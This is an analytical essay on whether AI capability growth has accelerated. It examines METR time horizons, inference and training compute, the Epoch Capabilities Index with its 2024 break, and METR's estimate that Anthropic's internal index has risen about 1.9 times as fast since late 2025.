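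This would fit a bend in the time-horizon trend without a bend in the compute trend. It also implies that the faster growth is temporary. The extra doublings would remain, but growth would slow towards its old pace, much as the growth of language-model compute did in 2020.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they now spend on reinforcement learning, so it is uncertain when this catch-up will end. METR's latest results, from November 2026, still showed fast progress.

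### What longer reasoning costs

Inference compute is the other candidate. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for inference every time the model is used. If the gains come mostly from inference, they get expensive quickly.

Ord tried to separate the two effects by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he took to be its base. He first estimated how well the reasoning model would do if it wrote no more than the base model did, then counted the rest of the gain as the effect of longer reasoning. In percentage points:

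| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first benchmark, the longest reasoning was about 30 times as long as the base model's answers. Ord's later essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, concludes that reinforcement learning improves models too little at a fixed answer length to drive AI progress.

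The shares depend on how one divides the joint effect of training and inference. The base model could not have used 30 times as many tokens productively without the extra training, so the gain in the second column comes from both. In an earlier analysis, two Epoch AI researchers credited each with about half. Ord's figures also come from one pair of models, so they can't show what happens when developers scale up reinforcement learning in a model that already reasons.

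Ord then applied the argument to METR's trend in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*. METR lets agents use tokens until their performance levels off, so its horizons measure what a model can do almost regardless of cost. Ord read the costs off a METR chart and divided them by the time each task takes a human. A human engineer cost about $120 an hour. At their most efficient, agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3). At its horizon of about an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, and GPT-5 cost $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.

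Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concludes that unsustainable growth in inference compute partly drives METR's trend, and that practical uses will lag further and further behind it. He calls the evidence moderate. The chart covered few models, and METR's prices for some OpenAI models were estimates that may be several times too high. The claim is about change over time, but he didn't plot hourly cost against release date. Grok 4 came out a year after the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had the same lowest hourly cost.

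In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt disputes this conclusion. An agent might spend $10 on a task that would cost $100 in human labour, and its successor $100 on a task that would cost $1,000. The cost per task has risen tenfold, but both agents cost a tenth as much as a human, so developers could repeat that step indefinitely. If the successor instead spent $100 on the original task, it would cost as much as a human, and repeating the step would make it more expensive than one. Greenblatt calls only the second case "inference scaling" and suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind.

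His charts use invented data, so they help clarify the question but aren't evidence for an answer. Ord already measures hourly cost relative to human cost, so the two largely agree on what to measure but disagree about whether that ratio rose. Plotting the time horizon at a fixed fraction of human cost against release date would settle most of the disagreement.

Newer evidence partly supports each of them. METR quotes two findings in a July 2026 note on measures of ability. Gundlach and colleagues found that a fixed level of capability gets much cheaper over time, while frontier performance keeps requiring more spending. On GPQA Diamond, roughly half of the measured progress was associated with higher inference spending, and at a fixed cost scores improved about half as fast. This factor of about two is close to the size of the speed-up in METR's horizon, though GPQA Diamond tests science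 questions rather than long tasks. McFadyen and colleagues, however, found that newer models improve mainly by solving more tasks and solving them more reliably, and less by using compute more efficiently. Extra spending on an older model would not produce those gains.

METR found something similar when it ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. It estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 of labour on each 1% improvement, then looked for the budget at which humans become better value for money than agents. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 that budget was zero, because their apparent improvements disappeared on retesting. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, and the highest such budget was about $3,000. More inference would not have closed the gap between the generations. However,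 running the experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so the result is weak evidence about the cost of reasoning.

The Decoder notes that METR did not test the newest models. Anthropic reports that one of them, Claude Opus 5, scores twice as high as Opus 4.8 on Frontier-Bench at a lower cost per task. Spending more on inference can't explain that kind of progress. Rising inference compute probably explains part of the speed-up since 2024, but it has not been the only source of gains.

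### Telling compute from algorithms

Compute growth and algorithmic progress are collinear in METR's trend. If the horizon doubles every 196 days and compute grows fivefold a year, all of these combinations fit:

| Effect of ten times the compute on the horizon | Algorithmic progress per year |
|---|---|
| 2.0-fold | 15-fold |
| 2.8-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 6.3-fold | none |

Whitfill and colleagues chose the middle row because of the Llama and Qwen models. They estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9-fold to 37-fold. That interval includes even the 33-fold rate that the recent pace seems to require.

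Those two families vary compute and hold the algorithms fixed. The opposite comparison fixes the goal and measures how much compute developers need to reach it in different years. In translation, OpenAI found that the Transformer beat a design from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute, an improvement of about fourfold a year. For image recognition at the level of the ResNet-50 model, efficiency doubled only every 17 months. By some measures, NanoGPT has become 700 times more efficient since GPT-2 in 2019, or about 2.5-fold a year.

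Fixed goals can mislead because later developers know the goals are reachable and can train on the output of stronger models. Fixed goals also miss methods that help only in large training runs. A cleaner experiment would be to train models with the methods of 2022, 2024 and 2026, each at several fixed levels of compute, and measure their time horizons with the same inference budget. If the 2026 methods gave much longer horizons at every level, compute growth could not explain the gain. Repeating the test with larger inference budgets would show how much of the gain depends on longer reasoning.

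A real slowdown in compute growth would provide similar evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so for now their compute can grow faster than chip production if they take a larger share. Epoch AI expects that within a few years their growth may depend much more closely on total production. If growth in training compute fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, a 196-day doubling time would lengthen to about 11 months under the proportional rule. If algorithms instead kept improving 3.4-fold a year regardless of compute, it would lengthen to about eight and a half months.

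## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the 2024 acceleration

METR's time horizon depends on a single suite of tasks, which has few tasks left that the newest models can't do. The ECI avoids this problem by combining dozens of benchmarks, from easy ones that old models could partly solve to hard ones that the newest models still fail. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the method, which Epoch AI developed with researchers at Google DeepMind.

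### From benchmark scores to one number

The method predicts each model's score on each benchmark:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\bigl(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. METR's success curve has the same shape, but METR measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, while Epoch estimates it from the models' scores.

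Models that took several benchmarks tie the scale together. Suppose three models have these results:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – |
| B | 88% | 12% |
| C | – | 50% |

If both tests have a slope of 1, a score of 88% means a model is 2 units above the test's difficulty, and 12% means it is 2 units below. B is therefore 2 units above A, and C is 2 units above B. So C is 4 units above A, although they never took the same test.

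This depends on the slopes. If the hard test's slope were 0.5, B's score of 12% would put B 4 units below that test's difficulty, and C would be 4 units above B. With the models released a year apart, the index would rise by 2 units in the first year and 4 in the second, instead of 2 in each. A wrong slope can therefore create a bend, and estimating the slope well takes several models with scores on both tests. The Rosetta Stone study had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

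The equation doesn't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Epoch sets both by fixing the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Choosing different scores would multiply every slope by the same factor, so the ratio of the slopes before and after a break would stay the same.

The equation also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. This works fairly well, but Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a photo was taken.

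### Revising an index without re-scoring old models

The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has a simpler design. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it is a weighted average of scores on nine tests. When the firm swaps an easy test for a hard one, every model's average falls. Three models had these scores before and after its revisions of August and September 2026:

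| Model | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 |

The July scores come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* and the September scores from Artificial Analysis. The models hadn't changed between the two. If the firm re-scores every model after a revision, the whole series moves to the new scale and the revision creates no break. If it re-scores only recent models, the older scores stay on the old scale, and a break test will detect a break where the scale changes.

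Version 5 of the index, released on 28 October 2026, caused this problem. Globaia, a website that had used the index to chart progress since 2023, switched to the ECI because version 5 had re-scored only the newest models. Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58 points, three fewer than Opus 5 had in July. A series of record scores that combined the versions without adjustment would leave out Opus 5.5 and show no progress since July.

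Adding a constant to the new scores would not fully repair the series, because revisions can lower some models' scores more than others. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 12 points in the earlier revisions, while the two Claude models lost 10. The Chinese technology news article *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, from IT之家, reports that version 5 also widened the gap between the overall leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. A revision that spreads models further apart can change the slope of a trend as well as its level.

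Alongside version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. It covers the main language models since November 2022 and uses a method modelled on the ECI's.

Epoch refits the whole ECI whenever it adds models or benchmarks, which keeps all the scores on one scale but can change old ones. Between December 2025 and September 2026, GPT-4's score rose by 0.4 points and Claude 3 Opus's fell by 0.1, while Llama 3-70B's rose by 3.4. Scores for new models can also change quickly. Claude Opus 5's rose from 159 in July 2026 to 161.6 in September, which equals about two months of progress at the recent pace. An analyst who finds a break near the end of the series should therefore test for it again after the next refit.

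### The break of April 2024

In December 2025, Epoch AI tested the ECI for a break using 149 models released since December 2021. It kept the 17 that had set a record, and fitted two joined lines at each of 5,000 candidate dates:

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.9 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
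| Break date | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

BIC and the similar AIC both favoured the bend over a straight line. The AIC values imply an F-statistic of about 10. When the analyst searches for the break date, the threshold is about 10 in the twelve-model example and somewhat lower with 17 models. The break therefore passes, but with little margin for correlated errors.

The data from before 2023 are weak. Few benchmarks from that time overlap with later ones, and Epoch had to relax its usual rules to include the older models. Only four of the 17 records came before GPT-4. The earliest, DeepMind's Gopher, scored 104, with an interval from 82 to 110.

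The old pace depends heavily on these few scores. From Gopher in December 2021 to GPT-4 in March 2023, the record rose by about 17 points a year, faster than it did after the break. From GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to GPT-4, it rose by only about 7 points a year. Epoch reports that leaving out the models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions. Without those models, though, the comparison depends even more on GPT-4. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year. No later model has led for much more than three months.

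### How soon the index would show an acceleration

The Rosetta Stone paper also tests how quickly its method would detect a future acceleration. It simulates models whose capability grows steadily until a set date and then grows faster, while new benchmarks keep getting harder at the old pace. It scores each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and estimates capabilities from the scores. It then fits a line with one bend to the leading models and counts an acceleration as detected if the ratio of the line's two slopes passes a threshold.

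With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling of pace after two to three months. Noise affected detection time most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

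This speed comes with many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. If the prior probability that the pace doubled is 20%, and the method always detects a doubling, an alarm raises that probability only to about 40%. The researchers recommend using alarms as a reason to investigate further.

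The simulations also had more data than forecasters usually do. One typical set-up had 600 models spread over ten years. The simulated models followed the assumed trend apart from random noise, whereas real models have correlated errors and developers choose which benchmarks to report.

### Epoch's April 2026 study

The December analysis had compared one bend with no bend. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested a wider range of curves on four measures of capability:

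- the ECI, from March 2022 onward;
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, from the revised suite;
- a mathematics index that Epoch built from several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and problems in the style of a US school competition;
- an index based on WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
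|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a+bt$ | Stays constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Can jump and change slope between groups |
| Line with at most one bend | BIC decides whether to bend | Changes once or not at all |
| Log-augmented line | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | Rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | Rises by the same amount each year |
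| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | Rises at a rate that depends on $p$ |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | Becomes infinite at $t_0$ |

Epoch used expanding-window cross-validation to judge the curves by their forecasts rather than their fit to past data. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured how far the predictions missed later models. It then added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the series. Epoch had decided in advance to focus on errors over the following six months.

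Epoch repeated the analysis with four versions of the data to check that more frequent releases were not creating the acceleration, and the broad conclusions held in all four. In one version, Epoch drew straight lines between successive records and used a value for every day, so that months with many releases counted no more than months with few. In another, it used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

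The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across these three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

Epoch compared the curves while leaving out one model, or one block of days, at a time. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials counted among the best. Several curves that speed up continuously met this standard on each measure, so the study doesn't establish that the trend has a sharp corner.

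The split also benefits from hindsight. Nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models in June 2024, when none had been released, and the method requires the analyst to assign each model to a group. Cross-validation reduces the risk of overfitting a curve, but it doesn't correct for choosing the groups after seeing that one of them did well. However, the launch of reasoning models was well documented, so Epoch had better grounds for this split than for a date found by searching the data.

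WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line gave the best forecasts. In this test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. If so, WeirdML is a partial control series for that training. But it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, and those models were already in the series when Epoch's forecasts for it began in January 2025. A break in September 2024 could therefore easily have gone undetected.

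### How much reasoning models explain

The December 2025 analysis seems to conflict with the idea that reasoning models caused the acceleration. It dated the break to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and its 90% interval ended three weeks before the release.

The conflict may come from the kind of curve Epoch AI fitted. Its December analysis forced the two lines to meet, so it could not show a jump. In September 2026, Epoch published separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which do allow one. Record-setting reasoning models had gained about 14 points a year and record-setting non-reasoning models about 6. The reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher when the first reasoning models came out. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024. A fit that forces the lines to meet can therefore put the break well before September 2024,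 even if nothing changed until then.

But something does seem to have changed earlier. The best score among non-reasoning models rose only 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then 11 points over the next year, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already 3.5 points above Claude 3 Opus four months into that rise, before any reasoning model was available.

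The slope of 6 points a year averages the flat year and the fast one, and it depends heavily on GPT-4. Refitting Epoch's non-reasoning line without that one model gives these results:

| | With GPT-4 | Without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning slope (points a year) | 6.4 | 10.8 |
| Reasoning slope (points a year) | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Jump in September 2024 (points) | 4.7 | 4.9 |

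The jump hardly changes, but most of the difference between the slopes disappears. If GPT-4 was unusually far ahead of its time, other developers caught up in 2023, and the underlying pace was never as low as 6 points a year. If GPT-4 was on trend, progress really stalled and then sped up in early 2024, before reasoning models appeared. Either way, reasoning models can't easily explain the whole acceleration.

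Two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek provide a more direct test. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base model, less than a month later. R1 scores 139.7 on the ECI, 6.6 points more than V3. Epoch's compute estimates imply that R1 used about 18% more training compute. An increase of that size would ordinarily add less than 1 point, based on the Rosetta Stone study's estimate of how capability grows with compute.

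The switch to reasoning produced a large gain that general compute growth can't explain. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of R1's extra reinforcement learning from that of its longer reasoning.

For forecasts, the distinction between the jump and the slope matters more. Replacing ordinary models with reasoning models can produce a jump only once, and by 2025 that replacement was complete at the frontier. Further gains have to come from better reasoning models or better base models, and they continued at a steady rate of about 14 points a year until mid-2026. Epoch's comparison can't show how fast non-reasoning models would have improved over that time, because it treats every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model.

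### A bias that both indices could share

The three measures that accelerated in Epoch's April study mostly test programming and mathematics. Computers can often check answers in these fields, so the tasks are easy to use for both reinforcement learning and benchmarks. If developers began training heavily on such tasks in 2024, the ECI and the time horizon would both rise faster, even if progress elsewhere did not speed up. Epoch warns that the acceleration may be less general than it appears from the headline figures.

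The three results also overlap. The Rosetta Stone study's list of benchmarks and Epoch's mathematics index both include FrontierMath, the hardest MATH problems and the mock competition. METR's suite is not on that list, but the capability scores and METR's time horizons cover many of the same models. Capability scores account for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, so a change in one should usually appear in the other.

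This objection has two versions. The first is that developers tuned their models to particular benchmarks, so the scores overstate what the models can do. The Rosetta Stone study tested this by dividing benchmarks created since 2024 into those on which a leading developer had published results and those on which none had. If developers were tuning to the benchmarks they report, capability scores based on those benchmarks should be much higher than scores based on the others. They were 0.12 units higher, or about two months of progress at the pace since 2024. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps almost as large, with an average p-value of 0.22.

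This is some evidence against large-scale tuning. But the test compared levels of capability, not how fast they rose. It also used only recent benchmarks, so it couldn't show whether the unreported ones had the same bend in 2024. Some of the unreported benchmarks also test programming.

In the other version, models really did improve faster, but only at checkable tasks. The gains would then be genuine, and the common driver would be training aimed at such tasks. Comparing reported with unreported benchmarks can't rule this out. WeirdML's straight trend doesn't rule it out either, since WeirdML also consists of automatically scored coding problems. At most, the trend suggests that the speed-up may not have reached every kind of coding.

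The indices do not always move together, which counts a little against a single bias that affects both equally. The Rosetta Stone study's conversion from capability to time horizon implies that, given R1's 6.6-point gain over V3, its horizon should have been 2.8 times as long as V3's. METR's estimates on the old suite were 18 minutes for V3 and 27 minutes for R1, a ratio of only about 1.5. Both estimates have wide intervals, so this comparison is weak evidence.

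A better test would be to fit the ECI twice, once to mathematics and coding benchmarks and once to everything else, and look for the 2024 break in each. A similar break in both would make it unlikely that the break reflects only training focused on mathematics and coding. The main obstacle is that few benchmarks outside those two areas can distinguish 2023 models from one another and also distinguish 2026 models from one another.

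## Anthropic's internal index and the 2026 acceleration

Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. It uses a similar method but adds Anthropic's private benchmarks to the public ones and covers the company's unreleased models. Scores on the two indices are not directly comparable, and outsiders can't recalculate the AECI.

The slope of the AECI matters to Anthropic because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety policy under which it assesses whether AI is dramatically speeding up AI development. The version in force since July 2026, summarised by Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, which is a slope ratio of 2. Second, the speed-up must plausibly be due to AI automating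 the research rather than to common drivers such as faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor all of its internal AI development by the time it meets these conditions, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI).

### The jump at Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic reported a bend in the AECI, in the system card (a technical report on a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The sharpness of the bend depended on where Anthropic placed the break:

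| Break at the release of | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

With the break in February, Mythos Preview is the only record-setting model after it, and it came out just two months later.

The system card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, shows how much the ratio depends on that one point. In that card, the AECI line through Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview lies about 5.8 points above the line and Opus 4.7 about 1.0 above it. To gain 5.8 extra points in the 61 days after Opus 4.6, the index had to rise 35 points a year faster than before. Over the 134 days after Opus 4.5, it had to rise only 16 points a year faster. These are the implied slope ratios, along with those for an imaginary Mythos Preview that lay as close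 to the line as Opus 4.7:

| Break at the release of | Last model 5.8 points above the line | Last model 1.0 point above the line |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

(The calculation assumes that the old line runs through the break point, so it doesn't reproduce Anthropic's fitted ratios exactly.)

The estimate of the old slope, for the period up to Opus 4.6, also fell from 15.7 points a year in the first card to 13.6 in the second. That revision alone would raise any ratio of the new slope to the old one by 15%.

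Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview, so it never entered the record series and couldn't lower the ratio. Mythos models are larger than Opus models, and the increase in size may have produced a one-off jump while the Opus models continued on the old trend. With only one record above that trend, nobody could tell such a jump from a new slope.

Anthropic did not think AI had caused the bend. The Mythos Preview card attributed the gains that Anthropic could identify to human research. The company had interviewed the people responsible, who said they had made their advances without much help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic didn't describe the advances, so outsiders can't check this account. The timing supports it, because the models available during the development of Mythos Preview were weaker. But this argument gets weaker with each generation, since Mythos Preview itself could help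 build the models that followed.

### Six more months of models

Later estimates settled near the bottom of the April range. The speed-up was 1.5 times or more in the Opus 5.5 system card, about 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card, and 1.9 in METR's assessment of 5 November 2026. METR found that the AECI rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year since. These estimates are not independent, because each adds a few models to the same series. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because METR included newer, unreleased models.

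The lower of the two April ratios has held up well. It implied that the index would rise 28.8 points a year after the break, almost exactly METR's figure. The higher ratio implied a rise more than twice as fast as the actual one.

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. The team relied on Anthropic's records and did not try the unreleased models itself.

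Three of those models most affected the apparent trend. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended in July, August–September and September–October 2026. If Mythos Preview had been a one-off jump and the old pace of 15 points a year had then resumed, the record would have risen about 7.5 points in the next six months, compared with 14.5 points if the trend had steepened to 29 points a year.

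The new scores were higher than the old pace would have produced. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone were consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos and no other change, but the internal models rule that out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives a more cautious account of METR's own conclusion, which is that the new models make a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump.

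They do not rule out a jump combined with a smaller change of slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) refitted METR's chart and found that the points also match a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. From a baseline of 15 points a year, that would mean about 24 points a year from now on, compared with 29 on METR's line.

The extra models may also add less evidence than their number suggests. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and are within 1.7 points of them. dprkay takes this to mean that they are different versions of the same underlying models. If so, their errors are closely correlated with those of the public models.

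The choice of dates also matters. For a model that never reached the public, METR could use the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, which is sensible if the analyst dates every model the same way. At 29 points a year, moving only the newest models' dates two months earlier would have the same effect as adding nearly 5 points to their scores, almost as much as the jump at Mythos Preview.

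### How firm the 1.9 is

METR gives the ratio a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR tried other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed among the benchmark tasks, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

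The assumption matters because Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on many tests. Under the ECI's formula, with a benchmark slope of 1, raising a score from 50% to 55% adds 0.2 units of capability, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. The size of a recent gain therefore depends heavily on how hard the last few tasks are, which is difficult to estimate because few models have solved enough of them. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 reflects the benchmark evidence better than the narrower interval does, and a ratio of 1.1 would hardly count as an acceleration.

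METR's main conclusion also rests on evidence other than the AECI. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. There was some disagreement within the team.

Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that "well-specified" tasks are those that a program or a language model can grade, as opposed to messier ones that are hard to define. The AECI may therefore be biased towards checkable tasks, as the ECI and the time horizon may be. METR accepts that this could lead to an overestimate of the acceleration, but adds that AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects, so the bias could run in either direction.

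### Adding other companies' models

When METR included models from all developers, the slope ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. If the recent slope is about the same in both series, a ratio of 1.4 implies an earlier slope of about 21 points a year instead of 15. Anthropic's baseline was slow compared with the rest of the industry, and part of its acceleration is catching up.

Bot Mutiny reports two interpretations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the combined series would be misleading instead.

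The blogger nostalgebraist offers a third explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. On the ordinary ECI, the speed-up of 2024 was mainly OpenAI's. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models, and it pulled ahead of its competitors. Anthropic's slope didn't change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. So each company had one doubling, at different times, and the frontier did not speed up twice to reach four times its original pace. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic's break is the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later.

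This explanation fits the fall from 1.9 to 1.4, because a series that already includes OpenAI's earlier speed-up has a faster baseline. It also avoids giving two similar breaks entirely different causes. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break. That timing counts against the explanation but doesn't refute it, because a company can release such a model well before it scales up the training behind it. Anthropic's monthly spending on reinforcement learning would be much better evidence. METR saw training compute for separate areas of the company's work, but those figures are not public.

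Other developers can serve as a rough control. If AI assistance were enough to double the pace, all companies that use it heavily should show some acceleration, yet Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October. This is only weak evidence against AI assistance as the cause, because Anthropic may have better internal models or use them more effectively.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

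METR's conclusions range from a fit to benchmark scores to an openly subjective guess:

| Conclusion | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models |
| Faster growth in training compute did not cause this | Internal compute data, which METR can't publish; METR is confident |
| Other causes played a large role in late 2025 | Judgment, partly from interviews |
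| AI now accounts for about 80% of the speed-up | A subjective estimate that METR calls substantially uncertain |

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, reports two complaints from sceptics. They said that the public report lacked rigour, largely because of the redactions, and that spending on compute, which is growing even faster than capabilities, seems to drive Anthropic's progress. The second complaint is compatible with METR's finding. Steady growth in compute could account for most of the 29 points a year without explaining any of the increase from 15 points a year.

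The published finding covers only training compute. Faster growth in compute for experiments, which Whitfill and colleagues model as a separate input, could also have steepened the line.

One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest of the remaining causes. Rodriguez says that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but that none of them can explain why it has lasted. That is a good argument against a single discovery that raises scores once, but a weaker one against a new training method that developers keep scaling up. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's slope stayed at its higher level after 2024, and nobody credits coding agents with that change.

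The direct evidence for AI's role is mostly testimony. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. In informal Slack polls, staff voted with emoji on how much more productive AI made them. In October, the average for the strongest internal model was about 12 times, double the average for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these votes as very weak evidence.

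In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing, and partly because people are bad at answering such questions. Anthropic also published a fourfold productivity figure with Mythos Preview. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this figure, taken literally, would mean that AI is as useful as having every employee work at four times the speed on everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considers that very unlikely.

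Code output is easier to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa (2026), of METR, worked out what the figure would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. In all the economic models he used, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. The result would be weaker if agents write longer code for the same purpose, and doubling each researcher's output would not double the rate of progress if experiments still have to wait for computing time.

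METR arrived at the figure of 80% by weighing everything it saw, and none of this evidence produces the figure by itself. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's text, much of the redacted material allowed several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together.

### Twice as fast as what?

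The 80% applies to the increase in the pace, and this makes a difference to the safety policy. The AECI's slope rose by 14 points a year, from 15 to 29. If AI accounts for 80% of that, it adds about 11 points a year, and Anthropic would still be gaining about 18 points a year without it. That gives three different ratios:

| Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Current pace against the old pace | 29 ÷ 15 = 1.9 |
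| Old pace plus AI's contribution, against the old pace | 26 ÷ 15 = 1.7 |
| Current pace against the current pace without AI's contribution | 29 ÷ 18 = 1.6 |

Anthropic's August risk report used a comparison of the third kind. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company did not believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. It had lost some confidence in that assessment because its task-based tests no longer captured further gains. The central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

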